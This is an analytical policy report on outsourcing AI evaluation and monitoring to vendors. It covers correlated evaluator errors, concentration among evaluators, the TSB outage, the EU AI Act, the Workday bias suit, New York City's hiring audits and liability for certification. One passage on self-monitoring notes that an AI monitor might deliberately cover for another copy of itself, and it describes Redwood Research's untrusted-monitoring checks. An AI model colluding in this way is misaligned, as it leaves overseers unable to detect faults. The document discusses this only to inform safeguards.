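Real evaluators' errors are never fully independent, because evaluators use many of the same benchmarks, learn from the same research and often depend on the same developer for information. Suppose that no current method can find 2% of faults, that evaluators' errors on the other 98% are independent, and that each evaluator still misses 10% of faults overall.

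| Number of evaluators | Chance that all miss the fault, if errors are independent | Chance with a 2% common blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 10 | One in ten billion | 2.0% |

With this small blind spot, the chance that all ten evaluators miss the fault is 200 million times what the simple calculation gives. Most of the benefit comes from the second evaluator, and hiring more after that hardly helps unless they use a different method.

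Many vendors now use language models to grade tests and monitor other models, and there is direct evidence that different language models make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Some agreement is inevitable on multiple-choice questions, which offer few wrong answers. But the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. A lender that buys two monitors based on different leading models may therefore get less protection than it expects.

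### How concentrated is AI oversight?

A few evaluators already work for most of the leading developers. METR has examined the internal use of AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and Irregular has tested models for the same four companies. Irregular's open internet connection affected tests for all four, and is the clearest known case of a shared error in AI oversight. The reliance on a few evaluators is hard to change quickly because qualified people are scarce. A new evaluator would probably have to recruit its experts from existing evaluators or from the developers.

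Larger companies have also been buying firms that test and protect AI systems. In 2025, Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, Check Point bought Lakera, and CrowdStrike bought Pangea. Accenture agreed to buy Faculty in January 2026, and OpenAI said in March that it would buy Promptfoo, whose tools companies use to look for weaknesses in AI applications.

New testing firms keep starting up, so these purchases don't prove that the market has become concentrated. A small firm may also do better work with a large owner's money and data. But OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo creates a conflict of interest, because a customer may use Promptfoo's tools to choose between OpenAI's models and a competitor's. Promptfoo's main tool is open source, so customers can check how it scores each model, which many commercial products don't allow. A lender can protect itself with a contract that requires notice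 if anyone buys its testing vendor, and that lets the lender leave without a penalty if the new owner also makes the model being tested.

Some monitors run on the same models they watch, or on closely related ones. OpenAI said in March 2026 that it was using one of its most capable models to monitor its internal coding agents. This has advantages, because a strong model can follow complicated work and the developer does not have to send confidential code to anyone else. But a monitor trained on similar data may miss a mistake for the same reason the model made it. It might also deliberately cover for another copy of itself. Researchers at Redwood Research, who call this arrangement "untrusted monitoring", suggest planting known bad actions among the real ones to see whether the monitor reports them. An outage may also disable both the monitor and the model if they run on the same developer's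 service.

A lender's monitoring service, explanation tool and testing firm could come from three separate vendors and all send their work to the same language model without the lender knowing. Business Quarter makes this point about banks that reach a model developer through another software supplier. The lender should ask each vendor which models and cloud services it uses, and record the answers in one place.

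### Evaluators that run on someone else's computers

Evaluators also depend on a small group of companies for access to models and the large amounts of computing power they need. Some of these companies are closely connected. For example, Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* separates authority over an evaluation's design from control of the computers, data, money and model access it needs. The researchers treat a grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as it lasts, but free credits from a provider as only under the evaluator's partial control, because the provider can withdraw them. By this standard, METR controls its budget more fully than its tests, because it receives free tokens from several developers.

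The researchers applied these distinctions to 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the infrastructure achieved partial independence at most. The sample is small, the projects were chosen partly because they were well documented, and African evaluators have far less computing power than METR or Apollo. But the researchers found a similar division in three joint exercises by an international network of government AI safety institutes, most of them from rich countries. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute progressed from labelling data to designing tasks on fraud and phishing, but there is no record that it ran any models.

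There can be fewer separate checks than evaluators. If ten institutes write tasks and two of them run every test, a setup error by those two affects the results for all ten institutes' tasks. A network of evaluators could reduce this risk by having another member rerun some of the tests on computers it controls.

### When a shared vendor is the better choice

The best argument for sharing a vendor is that a vendor with many clients may make fewer mistakes. A monitoring firm that serves 500 lenders can discover a new kind of fraud at one and protect the other 499 the same day. CrowdStrike says it uses data from its customers' machines to improve its detection. The argument is plausible, but this is the vendor's own account, and it includes no figure for how many more attacks the company catches as a result. The outage also came through the system that delivers rapid updates, which can spread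 mistakes as well as protections to every client.

Vendors can pass on what they learn only if their contracts allow it, and confidentiality may have prevented Irregular from doing so. Lenders that share a monitoring vendor should let it pass on anonymised descriptions of faults, or they will have the risks of a shared vendor without much of the benefit.

The more harm a joint failure causes, the more a shared vendor must outperform separate vendors to be the better choice. Suppose a shared vendor misses 5% of faults, separate vendors each miss 10%, and an undetected fault at a single lender costs $1 million. Ten lenders using separate vendors with independent errors would expect to lose $1 million in total. With a shared vendor, there is a 5% chance that all ten fail at once, so the expected loss is lower unless a joint failure costs more than $20 million, twice the cost of ten separate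 failures. If the separate vendors would all miss the same 2% of faults, the threshold rises to about $27 million, because using separate vendors then gives less protection against a joint failure.

The conclusion is different for dangers where one failure is enough to harm everyone. Suppose ten developers each have a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, and an attacker needs only one of them. With separate evaluators who each miss 10% of such models, the chance that at least one gets through is 65%. With one shared evaluator it is 10%, or 5% if that evaluator misses only 5% of such models. It would therefore be safer to have the best evaluator examine every model, followed by a second that works differently, than to divide the models among many mediocre evaluators.

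A lender's situation is closer to the one in the first calculation. Sharing a vendor makes sense if the vendor is clearly more accurate, releases updates in stages and has clients that could manage without it for a few days. It makes less sense if most of the market uses the same credit model, because a fault in that model would leave refused applicants with few alternatives. A lender that shares a vendor can still keep a cheap check of another kind, such as having staff review 50 refusals a month.

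None of the vendors discussed here has published the figures needed to settle the question, but an accrediting body could produce them by testing two evaluators on the same 100 planted faults and publishing which ones each missed. If each misses 10 and their errors are independent, about one fault should get past both, so hiring both would cut the undetected faults from 10 to about one. If eight get past both, the second evaluator would cut the undetected faults only from 10 to eight, and the lender should spend the money on a different kind of test.

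## Who is held responsible when a bought control fails?

When a vendor's work fails, someone has to answer for the damage, whether or not the company shares that vendor with its competitors. After TSB Bank's computer migration in April 2018, British regulators showed whom they expect to answer for it.

TSB was moving its 5.2 million customers from systems run by its former owner, Lloyds, to a new platform. SABIS, the technology arm of TSB's Spanish parent company, designed and built the platform and was responsible for testing it. The data transferred safely, but online, mobile and telephone banking began to fail almost immediately, and the disruption affected all 550 branches. TSB took until December to return to normal and paid customers £32.7 million in redress, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of British banks.

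The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) to TSB describes two occasions when the bank relied too heavily on its supplier, SABIS. One involved the testing of TSB's new platform, which ran on two data centres at once so that one could carry on if the other failed. TSB had planned to test them together, but in the weeks before launch SABIS proposed testing only one. TSB's technology staff agreed informally, kept no record of the decision and did not tell senior management. After launch, errors in how the two centres were configured cut off customers using the app and website. Testing both centres together might have found some of these errors.

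TSB also asked SABIS to confirm that it was ready. SABIS replied on April 5 with a letter expressing confidence, although some tests were unfinished. The letter cited assurances that subcontractors had given with caveats. The PRA found that these confirmations were partly statements of good intention rather than fact, and that TSB never checked whether SABIS had examined its subcontractors' assurances critically.

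In December 2022 the Financial Conduct Authority fined TSB £29.75 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £18.9 million. The total of £48.65 million would have been £69.5 million without a settlement discount, according to the PRA. Four months later the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620, reduced from £116,600. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) to Abarca found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure TSB supervised SABIS adequately. He had assured the board that SABIS was ready, but the board's papers did not include the letter he relied on.

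Abarca had shown some caution by helping to persuade the bank to postpone an earlier launch date. It was no defence that SABIS belonged to the same group as TSB, or that the subcontractors' contracts complied with the outsourcing rules. An executive at the lender in the earlier example could make the same mistake by telling the board that a testing firm considers the credit model ready, without asking which tests the firm has finished.

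### Who does what under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives duties to both sides of a purchase. The "provider" is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name, and the "deployer" is the company that uses it. The Act treats scoring people's creditworthiness and screening job applicants as high-risk uses, so the lender and the developer of its credit model would divide the duties as follows.

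| Task | Provider (the model's developer) | Deployer (the lender) |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manage risks, check training data, write instructions and show that the system complies | Assess the effects on people's fundamental rights |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it | Appoint people with the skill and authority to do so |
| Monitoring | Collect and study data on performance after sale | Watch the system in use and report risks |
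| Records | Build in automatic logging | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Explanation | Supply the information the lender needs to interpret results | Explain the system's role in a decision to the person affected |

A lender that puts its own name on a bought model, or substantially modifies it, takes on the provider's duties. The lender's monitoring vendor and testing firm generally have no duties under the Act for the credit model, because they neither sell it nor use it on applicants. The lender can hire them to help with its own duties, but it remains responsible for meeting them.

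Kalkar and colleagues point to a provision that helps companies that build general-purpose models into their own systems. It requires the models' developers to give these companies information, but lets the developers protect trade secrets.

The Act seldom requires an outside assessment of a high-risk system. Providers of credit and hiring systems assess their own compliance. A notified body, the kind of certifier PIP had, must take part in assessing some biometric systems, mainly where the provider has not fully applied recognised standards. One must also take part in assessing AI in products, such as medical devices, whose safety laws already require a notified body.

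The EU's code of practice goes further for the most capable general-purpose models by setting out when independent assessments are required, Tech Policy Press notes. Developers that sign the code promise to have qualified outside evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. They can skip this if the model is as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The code gives a public call open for 20 working days as an example of a sufficient search. Developers that find nobody must account for the extra uncertainty when they assess the risk. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. The exception for similar models also leaves much to the developer's own judgement, which an outside evaluator is supposed to check.

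The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. The duties for high-risk systems were also due to start on August 2, 2026, but in May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

European data protection law already applies to some vendors. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The court reasoned that an applicant would otherwise have a gap in her protection, because the lender that refused her would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

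### Can applicants sue the vendor?

An American court is considering a similar question about hiring software. WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) reports that Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday, and none hired him. In 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers, alleging that Workday's algorithm had discriminated against him.

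Workday argued that discrimination law applies to employers, not to companies that sell them software. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers handed Workday's software some of the traditional work of rejecting candidates and moving others forward. Selling an employer a spreadsheet would not make the seller an agent, because the employer would still choose among the candidates.

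In May 2025 Lin preliminarily allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join an age discrimination claim as a group. She later refused another request to dismiss claims, Sellers (2026) reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. Workday had also argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge called this argument "odd" because it could expose the California company to every other state's laws instead.

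On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the group suing over age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to reject wider claims based on race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that employers switch on and configure the disputed features themselves, that their recruiters decide whom to reject, and that there is no evidence the software scored most of the 15,000. Workday also says that applicants, in their declarations, describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

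That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because most applications fail and people who join a lawsuit about rejection have usually been rejected. Their accounts can't show whether the software changed anyone's chances. But Workday's point about missing evidence is serious. If neither side can show whom the software scored, thousands of applicants may have to prove their cases separately, which few could afford. The court will hear both requests on March 9, 2027, and has not yet decided whether Workday discriminated against anyone.

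If Mobley wins, employers can still be held liable, because an agent's liability does not cancel that of the company it acts for. A Connecticut law in force since October 2026 makes this explicit by barring employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). The agency argument would apply more easily to some vendors than to others. The firm that built the lender's credit model takes part in every decision. A firm that tests the model once, or monitors it without blocking anything, is much less directly involved, and an applicant would probably need a different legal argument against it.

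### New York City's bias audits

A 2021 New York City law, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. They remain responsible for complying even if the vendor commissioned the audit. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to Mills.

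The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 200 of 1,000 men and 120 of 1,000 women, the rates are 20% and 12%, and the ratio for women is 0.6. Federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, although it may still face a discrimination claim.

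Several employers may also rely on one audit that pools their data. Suppose ten employers each have 100 male and 100 female applicants. At nine of them, the tool advances 20 men and 20 women. At the tenth, it advances 20 men and only 10 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.5. The pooled figures are 200 of 1,000 men and 190 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.95. The tenth employer could publish the pooled ratio even though its own is much worse.

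Lucas Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found only 18 published audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may have been exempt, because the city's rules cover only tools that carry more weight than any other factor or that override human decisions. Employers judge for themselves whether a tool fits that description, so outsiders cannot tell an employer that broke the law from one that decided it was exempt. An employer with a bad audit result also has a reason to conclude that its recruiters, not the software, make the decisions.

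Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024). They found that most companies considered their tools exempt, that auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and that people disagreed about who counted as an independent auditor. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* similarly concludes that the law appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

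Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city agency in charge had received only two complaints in two years. When the comptroller's auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, three-quarters never reached the agency. The agency reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. An agency that waits for complaints will receive few about hiring software, because applicants rarely know that a tool has ranked them.

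### Should a certificate protect the company that buys it?

New York relied on penalties to make companies buy audits. Supporters of independent verification organisations (IVOs) often prefer to offer a reward. Under the model promoted by the nonprofit Fathom, a state sets goals for AI safety and licenses expert bodies to write the technical criteria and check whether companies meet them. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes how a company volunteers for certification to a higher standard of care, for example on children's safety, and in return gains protection from some legal risk.

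One way to protect certified companies is a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume that the company had taken proper care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* attributes this idea to Fathom's proposal. American laws and drafts differ widely on how much a certificate should count.

| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Legal effect |
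|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813, earlier version | Dropped | Certified developers would have gained a shield from injury lawsuits |
| California's SB 813, as enacted | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | An audit is relevant evidence, but does not settle a case |
| Connecticut's pilot programme | Enacted | Certification helps a company in court without fully protecting it |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft from June 2026 | People could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct |

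AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the shield in the earlier version of California's law. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the final wording, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* confirms that taking part is voluntary. California has until January 1, 2028 to set its criteria for IVOs. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea, and an Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence.

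The argument for protection starts with the disadvantages of voluntary testing. A company pays for the audit, and a future claimant may be able to use the report to prove that the company knew about a fault. A competitor that avoids testing saves the money and can say it didn't know. *Market Development*, from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, suggests that legal safe harbours could encourage companies to seek certification. Fathom also expects verified companies to find it easier to get insurance and win customers.

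An invented example shows how reducing certified companies' liability can lower expected harm but leave victims with part of the loss. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing $500 million of harm and must pay for all of it, an expected cost of $10 million. An audit costs $2 million and would cut the chance to 1.8%, saving only $1 million, so the developer does not buy it. If certified companies had to pay only half of any damages, the developer's expected bill with the audit would be $4.5 million plus the $2 million fee, so it would buy the audit. Expected harm would fall from $10 million to $9 million, but the people harmed would bear half of that $9 million themselves.

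Suppose the developer could also install a safeguard that costs $1.5 million and cuts the chance of harm by 0.4 percentage points. A developer that must pay for all the harm would save $2 million in expected payments, so it installs the safeguard, which brings expected harm down to $8 million. A certified developer that pays for only half would save $1 million, so it doesn't install it. Legal protection then leads the developer to buy a mediocre audit instead of a good safeguard, and expected harm is $1 million higher.

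These figures hold only if courts reliably make developers pay, and courts may not. If claimants can rarely prove what caused their losses, a developer has little financial reason to buy either the audit or the safeguard, and a demanding certification scheme could help. But a company that already expects to win in court will not give up much for extra protection, so developers have the least reason to accept the bargain when the public would gain most from it.

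Critics fear that a purchased certificate would replace responsibility. AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers. California's law forbids fees that depend on the result but lets the assessed company pay, so verifiers can still hope for repeat business. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accepts that outsiders can reduce conflicts of interest and find risks that internal teams miss, but notes that it is still difficult to build tests that measure what assessors intend. A court that gave such a test great weight would be treating it as stronger evidence than it is.

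A rebuttable presumption would be especially hard on someone like the refused loan applicant. She would have to prove that a certified developer had been careless, and the developer holds the evidence. If a federal law also protected verifiers from ordinary negligence claims, she could not easily sue them either. The women with PIP implants could at least sue the certifier, and some won.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a better rule, under which an IVO's findings are "evidence, not verdicts". The IVO would report what it tested, what it found and what it could not assess, and regulators, courts, insurers and buyers would decide the consequences. Regulators and courts would receive the full findings, including confidential material, while the public would receive a shorter statement of the scope, result and limits. The IVO could return "insufficient evidence" as a result, so a developer could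 not pass by withholding documents. In their example, an IVO evaluates an AI tutor built on a frontier model, and the school, the tutoring company and the model's developer each receive the findings relevant to their own decisions.

California's final law comes close to this rule on lawsuits. A developer can show a court that it was audited, and a claimant can reply that the audit covered another version or that the developer ignored its warnings. Companies have less reason to volunteer for audits than they would under a liability shield, but they keep the incentive to fix what the audit finds.

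AI Frontiers instead proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that an insurer assesses the risk and loses money if it underestimates it. The insurer would have more reason to be accurate than a verifier that risks only its reputation. Insurance would work best for common harms that generate many claims. It would work less well for rare catastrophes, because insurers have almost no data on them and lose no more than the policy limit.

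### Would government evaluators be better?

The Trump administration has said it prefers liability to new rules for AI. But Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that there are few precedents for who must pay when an AI agent causes harm, or for how careful a developer has to be. Both the developer and the company that gives a model instructions shape its behaviour.

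Members of Congress have proposed several ways to assign liability for AI harms. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want companies that make or use advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when the models are misused.

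Other bills concern who does the checking. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by verifiers licensed through the Commerce Department. She has since revised it. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the revised bill and two Senate proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Congress has passed none of these proposals.

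A government evaluator with legal powers would resemble a resident bank examiner more closely than METR can. The developer would not choose or pay the individual evaluator, and could not end the arrangement after a critical report. But the government would still have to recruit from the same small pool of experts, and a future administration could tell its evaluators to be lenient.

Government approval can also displace responsibility. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a high-risk medical device blocks many injury lawsuits under state law. The catheter in that case had burst during a patient's heart procedure. A bill that requires approval of AI models should therefore specify how approval affects lawsuits. Transformer reports that none of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, and the SAFE AI Act's liability rule would help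 stop developers from using an evaluator's presence to avoid responsibility.

### What an indemnity can shift

A company that remains legally responsible can still try to recover its losses from the vendor through an indemnity, which can cover customer compensation, legal fees and system repairs. The indemnity also gives the vendor a financial reason to be careful.

A vendor's indemnity may cover only a small part of the loss. Suppose a lender pays its monitoring vendor $200,000 a year under a contract that caps the indemnity at two years' fees. The monitor misses a fault, and the lender has to pay $1,500 each to 3,000 wrongly refused applicants, a total of $4.5 million. The vendor owes at most $400,000, or about 9%. It may owe nothing if the lender chose the alert threshold and the contract excludes faults caused by the lender's own settings.

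The lender still owes applicants accurate reasons for their refusals, whatever its vendor has promised to pay, and some penalties cannot be passed on to someone else. British rules forbid financial firms to insure themselves against regulators' fines or to pay those imposed on their executives, so TSB could not pay Abarca's fine.

American courts disagree about whether a company can pass on the cost of violating civil rights law. In *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton Associates* (2010), a federal appeal court refused to let a property company recover the cost of making flats accessible to disabled people from its architect. The court thought owners who could shift the whole cost would have less reason to comply. In 2017, another appeal court allowed Los Angeles to pursue a contractor in a similar dispute. A lender whose vendor promises to cover discrimination claims should find out whether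 its local courts would enforce the promise.

Under new European product liability rules, software sold after December 9, 2026 will count as a product, and its maker also won't be able to use a contract to escape liability to anyone injured by a defect. The rules cover injury, damaged property and destroyed personal data, so they would help a patient harmed by faulty diagnostic software but not an applicant wrongly refused a loan.

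The lender can ask for a higher liability cap for the losses it fears most, and no cap if the vendor knowingly misreports a test. It should also ask for proof of insurance that covers AI failures, since standard policies leave gaps.
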